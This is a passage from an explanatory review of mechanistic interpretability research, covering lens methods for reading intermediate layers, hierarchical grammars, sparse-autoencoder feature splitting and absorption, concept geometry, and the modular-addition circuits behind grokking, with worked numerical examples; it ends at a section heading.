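Researchers can use the logit lens to see when a prediction forms. It applies the model's final scoring step to the vector at an earlier layer. In the models that Lad and colleagues studied, the resulting scores gave little indication of the final prediction until about halfway through the layers. After that, they moved closer to the final prediction, and neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens became more common. Near the last layer, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumbered those that raise them.

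The logit lens reads every layer as if it used the same directions as the final layer. A poor reading from an early layer could therefore mean that the information is missing, or only that the layer represents it in a different direction.

### What the model can report

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces a lens that corrects for this. The researchers calculated how a small change to the vector at one layer would change the model's final vectors, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

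J = average of (change in a final vector ÷ change in the vector at this layer)

scores ≈ scoring matrix × J × vector at this layer

Replacing the matrix J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The scores rank the tokens that the vector makes the model more likely to write at some point, not necessarily next. The method gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Typically only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

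In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the piece the model was about to write, in the last few layers.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the vector's values along two of them and changed nothing else. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answered 8. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for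 "big" to the one for "long".

On 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping "spider" took effect in earlier layers than swapping "8" itself, whereas both should have worked at the same depth if the "spider" direction already contained some "8".

Most of the model's representation of these concepts lies outside these directions. The researchers estimated a vector for each middle step from the model's average activations, without using the lens, and split it in two. The part that a few lens directions could express held only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also held the relevant lens directions fixed. So nearly all of the effect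 goes through the smaller part.

Not every task depends on the model's internal representation of the language. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that representation while it read the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell whether the passage contained a French sentence. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence alone does not show whether a task relies on it.

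Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, had similarly uneven effects. Accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation and summarization fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely dropped. Performance on math problems also dropped less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then holds the intermediate results.

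Anthropic compares these representations to the "global workspace" in a theory of how information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning, but takes no position on whether the models have experiences. The workspace seems to occupy the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Lens readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, which could be a failure of the lens, but a change at the same depth also appeared in an experiment that did not use the lens. The researchers replaced a country's token vector with a blend of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, the activations stayed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two as the blend changed.

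Anthropic also invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review the work and try to replicate it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is persuaded that such a store of intermediate results exists, but is less sure of its detailed properties. Nanda and two colleagues reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, including the cross-language ones, though the bands of layers were less distinct. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the replication had errors or the model was weaker.

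The most interesting discrepancy is on questions with an unstated middle step, where swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, the model can add the two without first working out the country and then its capital. Anthropic's result on depth is evidence against this in Claude, but the same swap could mean something different in another model.

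The lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can express, and it lists them without showing how they relate. If the list contains "dog", "gate" and "near", it does not show which is near which.

### Nested phrases

Grammar supplies much of that structure. In "the dogs near the gate", "the gate" is a phrase inside "near the gate", which is itself part of a longer phrase. A context-free grammar describes this kind of nesting with rules that replace one symbol by several others. Three rules are enough for a small example:

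- noun phrase → article + noun (probability 0.7)
- noun phrase → noun phrase + prepositional phrase (probability 0.3)
- prepositional phrase → preposition + noun phrase (probability 1)

"The dogs near the gate with a bell" has two readings, because the bell could belong to the gate or to the dogs. The inside–outside algorithm, a standard way to parse such sentences, handles both at once. Its inside pass goes from short stretches to long ones and calculates how likely each type of phrase is to produce each stretch. Leaving aside the choice of particular words, it gives:

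| Stretch | Type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "the dogs", "the gate", "a bell" | noun phrase | 0.7 |
| "near the gate", "with a bell" | prepositional phrase | 0.7 |
| "the gate with a bell" | noun phrase | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 |
| "the dogs near the gate" | noun phrase | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 |
| "near the gate with a bell" | prepositional phrase | 0.147 |
| all eight words | noun phrase | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.147 + 0.3 × 0.147 × 0.7 = 0.062 |

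The outside pass then goes back down and calculates how likely the surroundings of each stretch are. The surroundings of "the gate with a bell" are "the dogs near", which have probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Multiplying this by 0.147 gives 0.031, half of the total. So there is an even chance that "the gate with a bell" is a phrase in this sentence, which the inside pass alone could not have determined.

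Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that a model like BERT, which sees both sides of a gap in a text, can have weights that approximate this algorithm. They also found that trained models contain information about phrases. According to *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025), Zhao and colleagues proved that the algorithm is an optimal way to fill gaps in text from such a grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li reached related conclusions for models that predict the next token.

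Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist, and being able to read information about phrases from a model does not show how the model computed it. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite evidence that when nested and non-nested rules fit the training data equally well, transformers do not consistently favor the nested ones. Ordinary text often lets a model predict words without nested rules. For example, the small model that Braun and colleagues analyzed predicted "her" from two rough tendencies rather than from a parse.

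### Up the tree and down again

A next-token model has no access to the words that follow, so it needs a different procedure. After "the dogs near the", it could work up the parse tree to infer an unfinished noun phrase inside a prepositional phrase, then back down to predict the next word, which is probably a noun. Belief propagation, a general method for combining evidence along the branches of a tree, does this optimally if the tree always has the same shape.

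Doshi and colleagues studied this with the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial grammars with such a fixed tree. The top symbol expands into s symbols, each of those expands into s more, and so on for L levels, producing s^L tokens. Each symbol has m possible expansions, drawn at random when the researchers create the grammar. No two symbols share an expansion, so the tokens determine the whole tree.

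They created pairs of artificial languages that shared the rules at the upper levels but not at the lower ones, and trained 8-layer transformers on sentences of 16 tokens. As in OLMo, translations were most similar in the middle layers, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. A network built by hand to run belief propagation showed much the same pattern. Belief propagation would explain why translations are most similar in the middle layers, where the model has computed the levels that the languages share but has not yet converted them back into particular words.

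A matching pattern is fairly weak evidence that the trained networks run this procedure. When the tree is fixed, there is also a shortcut that goes up it in the same way but replaces the descent with one final step. The transformers resembled one procedure or the other, depending on how much data they were trained on and how often sentences mixed the two languages. However, the theory also led to a new prediction that subtracting from each layer whatever the previous layer linearly predicts should make translations more similar. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in language models trained on natural text.

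### Small units first, or broad categories first?

The random hierarchy model also suggests an order of learning. Two tokens with the same parent are two links apart in the tree, and two that share only a grandparent are four links apart. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that, on average over such grammars, the squared correlation between tokens d links apart falls as

squared correlation ∝ 1/m^d

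With m = 4, the squared correlation is 16 times smaller for tokens that share only a grandparent than for tokens with the same parent. A learner has to distinguish a correlation from chance fluctuations, whose squared size is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Detecting the weaker correlation therefore takes about 16 times as many examples.

The strongest correlations reveal the smallest units. Groups of tokens that come from the same symbol occur in the same contexts, so a learner can treat them as interchangeable and then repeat the process one level up. This is consistent with experiments in which transformers trained on limited data learn the rules only up to a certain level, and more data raises that level.

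Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, seem to have found the opposite. Their grammar has four main categories of 40 words each, M, N, P and Q, which always come in that order. N, P and Q are each split into two halves, and if the N word comes from the first half of its category, the P and Q words must too. The halves of P and Q are split again, with the same kind of matching. An unrelated fifth word comes at the start or end, so a word's position alone is not enough to identify its category.

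One hundred tiny transformers trained on this grammar learned the main categories first, then the halves and then the quarters. Early in training, one model's top 40 guesses for the last position were exactly the 40 words in Q, but it had not yet separated the allowed quarter from the other three. It was therefore predicting combinations it had never seen.

In the random hierarchy model, a higher level covers a longer stretch of text. In the grammar of Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, every string has five words, and a higher level is a broader class of word. Because the first result concerns text scale and the second concerns granularity, a model could learn short stretches before long ones and also learn broad classes before narrow ones.

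One principle might explain both, namely that networks first learn whatever is easiest to detect and most useful for prediction. The second grammar has 170 words. Knowing that the next word belongs to Q narrows the choice to 40, which reduces the uncertainty by about 2.1 bits, while each further halving reduces it by only 1 bit. The halves should still be easier to learn than the quarters, because the words from N and P both indicate the right half of Q, while only the word from P indicates the right quarter.

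The networks also differ a great deal. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott used transformers with one layer, one attention head and four numbers per token, which leaves little room for fine distinctions. They conclude that language models cannot learn to join word pieces before they learn grammar. But their grammar contains no word pieces, and the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues suggests that models should learn such strong local correlations early. A grammar that varied the length of the stretches and the breadth of the classes separately would be a better test.

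## Coarse and fine concepts in the same model

To predict what comes after the word "dog", a language model may need that specific concept or a more general one, such as "mammal" or "animal". When researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such concepts, the size of the dictionary partly determines which ones they find.

### When one entry becomes several

A small dictionary might have a single entry for punctuation, while a larger one often has separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. The penalty on using many entries at once encourages it, because a single entry for commas can represent both what commas share with other punctuation and what sets them apart, which would otherwise take two active entries.

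Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for splitting in how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. One of Google DeepMind's public autoencoders for the model has separate entries for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". A probe that uses both entries detects the letter clearly better than a probe that uses only one. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this splitting a serious problem, since both entries are easy to recognize and the finer distinction is sometimes useful.

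Absorption causes more trouble. In another of these autoencoders, an entry seems to detect tokens starting with "S" but is inactive on "short", where an entry for that word is active instead.

To see why training favors this, suppose that the model represents "short" as a "starts with S" direction plus a perpendicular direction for everything else about the word, each at strength 1. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct it perfectly:

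| Entries available | Active on "short" | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S"; the rest of "short" | 2 | 2 |
| "starts with S"; both directions combined | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure. But its "starts with S" entry must not activate on "short", or the reconstruction would include the "starts with S" direction twice.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a setting like this, where one feature occurs only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. An entry that seems to detect deception, for example, could miss some cases of it, and its description would give no reason to expect those misses.

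### Animals and mammals at right angles

If a model has its own representation of a general concept, its vectors should show how that concept relates to more specific ones. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) works out what this relationship should look like at the model's last step, where it scores each token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a stored vector for that token.

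Adding an "animal" vector to the final vector should make animal words more likely, but it should not make "dog" more likely relative to "robin". Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. Here is a small arrangement that works, with animal = (1, 0), mammal = (1, 1) and bird = (1, −1):

| Tokens | Stored vector | Score change from adding "animal" | Score change from adding "mammal" minus "animal" |
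|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Birds | (1, −1) | +1 | −1 |
| Everything else | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal". Park and colleagues proved that this holds in general if exact concept vectors exist:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

A specific concept is then the general concept plus a perpendicular refinement. By the same reasoning, the difference between "animal" and "plant" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".

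"Perpendicular" needs a definition here, because the model's scores do not fix the angles between its vectors. Doubling one coordinate of every stored vector and halving the same coordinate of the final vector leaves all the scores unchanged but alters the angles. Park and colleagues therefore transform the stored vectors so that they vary equally in every direction:

g(token) = C^(−1/2) × (token vector − average token vector)

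Taking the dot product of two centred vectors u and v after this transformation is the same as computing uᵀC⁻¹v on the original vectors, where C is the covariance matrix of the stored vectors. The aim is to make concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, perpendicular under this inner product.

For evidence, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They took the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that each had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then measured how far other words extended along it, on a scale where members should score 1 and non-members 0. The remaining members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own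 was also close to 0. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

They also added the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the final vector. The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06. The exact theory predicts no change for any reptile–mammal pair, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for many pairs shifted by a factor of three or more.

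### How much of the geometry is automatic

Some of this pattern would appear even if the categories meant nothing. For example, three unrelated words could have perpendicular vectors of length 1. If we invent a category that contains them, the average of their vectors is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the first word's vector minus the average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The dot product of these two is zero, as the theory requires for a real category.

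*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post about an early version of the work, reports the same pattern for categories made of random objects and for untrained stored vectors. Words for joy were also roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

The later version of the work includes two controls. In the first, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this result is close to trivial. If r is a random vector with the same length as the child vector v but unrelated to it, the cosine between v − r and r is −1/√2, or about −0.71, because the calculation subtracts r.

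In the second, more informative control, the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words and drew a separate 70% sample for each category, so a child's sampled words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosine fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. So meaning contributes something, but much less than the first control suggests.

That contribution may come from which words appear together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet's tree co-occur more often. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted the strength of co-occurrence between words d links apart as

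f(d) = 1.97 × e^(−1.235d)

Birds and fish are two links apart, as are flowers and trees, and any other pair of these four is four links apart. In word vectors that reproduce these numbers, the variance along the direction that separates animals from plants is f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4), or about 2.1. The variance along the direction that separates birds from fish is f(0) − f(2), or about 1.8. The broader split therefore has more variance. Nava and Wyart proved that this ordering also holds in larger binary trees, and they found it in simple word embeddings and in Gemma-2B's stored vectors.

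Their co-occurrence model also produces refinements that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. As with the circle of months, a language model can have this geometry without having developed it for any particular purpose, though it might still use it.

The pattern also seems limited in scope. Park and colleagues' transformation works only at the final layer. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested mathematical concepts in the activations of two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. Over 120 pairs of a concept and a more general "parent" concept, the cosine that the pattern predicts to be 0 was −0.67 to −0.68. With random parents it was −0.70, so a concept's vector was almost as unrelated to its actual parent's vector as to a random parent's.

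### Dictionaries with built-in levels

Temporal and Persistent SAEs separate features by how long they last. Three other designs separate them by how general they are.

The simplest is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, required the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest:

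loss = error using the first 2,048 entries + error using the first 6,144 + … + error using all 65,536

This removes much of the reward for absorption. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the first 2,048 entries include one for "starts with S" but none for "short". The squared error on "short" is then 2 if the "starts with S" entry stays inactive and 1 if it activates.

Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B. Both used about 40 active entries per token.

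| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary's general entry for female words stopped responding to "Lily" when the dictionary grew from 300 entries to 1,000. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 entries had a separate entry for "Lily" and also kept a general entry that still responded to the name. Training a Matryoshka dictionary took about 50% longer than training an ordinary one.

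A Matryoshka SAE does not record which specific entry belongs to which general one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built that into the design, using the geometry that two of them had helped to develop. Each general entry has its own small autoencoder, with 16 or 64 specific entries, which works in only 4 or 8 dimensions and runs only when the general entry is active:

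reconstruction = sum over active general entries of (general part + one specific refinement)

The loss adds a tenth of the error left when only the general entries are used, so these entries have to be informative by themselves. It also discourages them from overlapping.

On Gemma-2-2B, a hierarchical SAE with 64 specific entries for each general one reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that took four times as much computing. The comparison somewhat favors the hierarchical SAE, because it can use 32 refinements on top of its 32 general entries, while the standard one can use only 32 entries in all. Muchane and colleagues also compared the eight strongest entries at the end of a sentence with those at the end of its translation. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 of the 16 entries appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.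 The hierarchy is looser than WordNet's. For example, it places an entry for Stanford under one for the Bay Area, although Stanford is in the Bay Area and is not a kind of Bay Area.

An entry usually counts as the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test is too easy to pass. An entry that was active on 20% of all tokens and had no recognizable meaning passed as the parent of many others. An entry for times and days passed as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words.

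They therefore also require the vectors of both parent and child to point towards the direction that a probe finds for the child's concept in the activations. In their autoencoder, a child can be active only when its parent is, and each level, together with the more general ones, must reconstruct the activations. Training also moves unused children to parents that need them.

In GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 entries, this method produced more pairs that met both conditions than standard TopK or Matryoshka SAEs did, though its training favors the kind of pair being counted. It was competitive with Matryoshka on absorption and reconstructed activations better. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. Cao and colleagues report that some pairs in the tree still fail the second condition and that many entries are never active.

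### Whether the levels belong to the model

A hierarchy in one of these dictionaries is weak evidence of a hierarchy in the model. A Tree SAE's design forces its entries into a tree even if the activations have no such structure.

The concepts an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary, which adds to this worry. Bussmann and colleagues report that Leask and others found that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the entries in the larger one represent new concepts. If doubling kept the old entries unchanged and used all the added space for new concepts, that share would be half. So at least a third of the added space goes to describing more finely what the smaller dictionary already covered. An autoencoder trained on another autoencoder's entries also split one for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

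Peng and colleagues found that most features in small dictionaries had matches in all the larger ones. A larger dictionary can keep most of the old entries and still add finer versions of them, so the concepts may be fairly stable even though no particular dictionary size gives the correct list. The Matryoshka objective does not settle which list is correct, since *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. Granularity may also vary between models. Among the image networks that Cammarata retrained, the larger ones had neurons for narrower concepts.

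The best evidence that a general concept can belong to the model comes from the inactive "starts with S" entry. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for the first letter on Gemma's activations, without a dictionary. The entry for "short" pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the "starts with S" entry's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" when asked for the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the entry, ablating what was left had no significant effect.

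So Gemma also uses a shared "starts with S" direction for "short", and the gap is in the autoencoder's dictionary. The autoencoder creates the exact boundaries between entries, but the model itself uses at least one of the general concepts they divide up.

This result is about spelling and may not apply to "animal" and "mammal". The method also works only up to layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter to a later token. Matryoshka entries are better than standard ones for removing a single concept, but that test measures the effect on separately trained classifiers, not on the language model's answers.

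*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes steering a model towards a parent concept from the harder test of whether an edit fits the rest of the hierarchy. The harder test could, for example, involve changing "mammal" to "bird" in a middle layer while the model reads about an unnamed pet. The edit should change the model's answers about fur and eggs, but not its answer about whether the pet is an animal.

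## A fully decoded algorithm: modular addition in small transformers

The most complete account of an algorithm inside a transformer comes from small networks trained only on modular addition. Modular addition adds two numbers, a and b, and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, written (a + b) mod p. With p = 12, it works much like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Each number from 0 to p − 1 is a separate token with a random starting vector, so the network starts with no information about which numbers are close together. There are only p² possible questions, so researchers can train the network on some and test it on all the others, knowing exactly which ones it has seen.

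### From memorizing to generalizing

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that networks trained on small tasks of this kind can go from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen questions long after they have fitted the training data. This delayed generalization became known as grokking. It took more training with smaller training sets.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, read "a b =" and predicted the answer at the equals sign. With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained it on 30% of them, using weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. The network soon answered every training question correctly, as a lookup table would, but did badly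 on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%.

### Addition by rotation

The trained network represents each number as a point on several circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The number a then becomes

(cos(wa), sin(wa))

To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

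cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A full turn leads back to the same point, so the remainder needs no separate step. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the question, so the weights can store them. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the c with the highest total.

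Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43), so

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
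|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads the nearest wrong answers by only 1 − 0.623 = 0.377, but with all three frequencies it leads every wrong answer by 3.5. The wrong answers each total −0.5 because the cosines of seven evenly spaced points on a circle, starting at angle zero, sum to zero. The point at angle zero has cosine 1, so the other six cosines sum to −1. Those six form three pairs of equal values, and the three frequencies use one value from each pair, so their sum is half of −1.

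With p = 113, a single frequency would put the right answer only about 0.0015 ahead of its closest rival. The network used just five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are enough because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at others. For example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its strongest rival about 2.6.

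### Where the products come from

The identities need products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and much of what a transformer does is addition. But an attention head multiplies each value by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. In this network, a head's weight on a was close to

½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))

plus a similar term with sines, and b got nearly all the rest. If the values that the head moves contain cos(wa) and cos(wb), its output contains

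½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

Expanding the square gives −2cos(wa)cos(wb) and some unwanted terms. Two of the four heads computed products this way. The other two mainly made the numbers' vectors larger.

The MLP does the remaining computation. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in activation. Each frequency therefore mostly had its own group of neurons.

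### Testing the account by intervention

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores considerably raised its loss on unseen pairs. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, apparently because the rest was noise left over from training.

They did the same with the MLP's activations. If the network uses this algorithm, only ten directions there should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

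Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed from run to run, but the ablations had the same effects.

### The circuit forms before accuracy rises

Once the researchers knew the final frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. They used two measures. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it measures how well the new algorithm works alone. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it measures how well the network can still do by memorizing.

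| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | falls suddenly |

The network built the algorithm gradually, over thousands of passes through the training data, while its test accuracy barely changed. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the algorithm. But the researchers had to decode the finished network before they could define the measures used to track this progress, and they could not use those measures to predict when accuracy would jump.

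The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. A likely reason is that the algorithm can fit the data with smaller weights than memorization can. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and others used this idea in 2023 to predict two effects, and confirmed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on too little data. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement stops short of perfect accuracy.

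In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. The size of the weights at the start of training strongly affects whether it happens. So the delay is separate from the algorithm, and a network with enough training data can learn this kind of algorithm without any delay.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* why each run ends up with different frequencies. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no attention, mostly with p = 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which compete until one dominates, usually one that started out strong and whose incoming and outgoing weights were already nearly aligned. In their grokking runs, the network first memorized pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders,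 such as 5 + 4 and 4 + 5, and only later those that appeared in one order. Weight decay then removed the losing frequencies from each neuron.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always learn the same procedure. They called the one above the "clock" and described a second, the "pizza", which starts from the same circles but does not multiply the two inputs. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points:

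midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

For a fixed answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The score for a candidate c is then about

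|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor weakens the pizza algorithm's output when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1. Frequency 2 puts 5 and 1 closer together and gives 0.90 for that sum, so a network benefits from using several circles here too.

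The researchers compared two transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always gave both numbers equal weight. In the equal-weight network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network's accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs of numbers with particular differences, as expected from the pizza formula. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary network reached 100%.

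They also trained networks in between. Stronger attention favored the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn it. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular number vectors, and some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The true share with circles may be higher, because the test required the four main directions of variation to be almost pure waves, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail.

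Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and looked at the total input to each first-layer neuron, which is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal for every neuron in a group, the group receives only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza. φ and φ′ were nearly equal in most neurons, whether the network had ordinary or equal-weight attention. The researchers also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' example of a clock and found the same disc in it. They conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The only design that did not produce a disc had no attention and received the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together. It kept the two angles separate, which gives the shape of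 a doughnut's surface.

This dispute is about how a network computes cos(w(a+b)). Nanda and colleagues' ablations mainly tested whether the network has that quantity after the MLP and uses it to score the answers. Both procedures require this. Networks whose neurons receive similar inputs can still differ. In Zhong and colleagues' two examples, the score of the right answer depended much more on the difference between a and b in the equal-weight network than in the ordinary one. The simplest reading is that real networks fall between the two pure types, and most are closer to the pizza procedure than researchers first thought.

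Neurons can supply products without attention, as in the networks that He and colleagues trained. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives 2cos(wa)cos(wb) plus other terms, and ReLU has a component that behaves somewhat like a square. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with x² or |x| after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, which have no square-like component, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level.

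But squares leave errors that do not cancel. With p = 7 and all three frequencies, the right answer to 5 + 4, which is 2, scores 1.25. The answers to 4 + 4 and 5 + 5, which are 1 and 3, each score 0.375, and the rest score −0.5. The network still gets the sum right, but by a smaller margin than the clock algorithm would.

### One algorithm behind the variants

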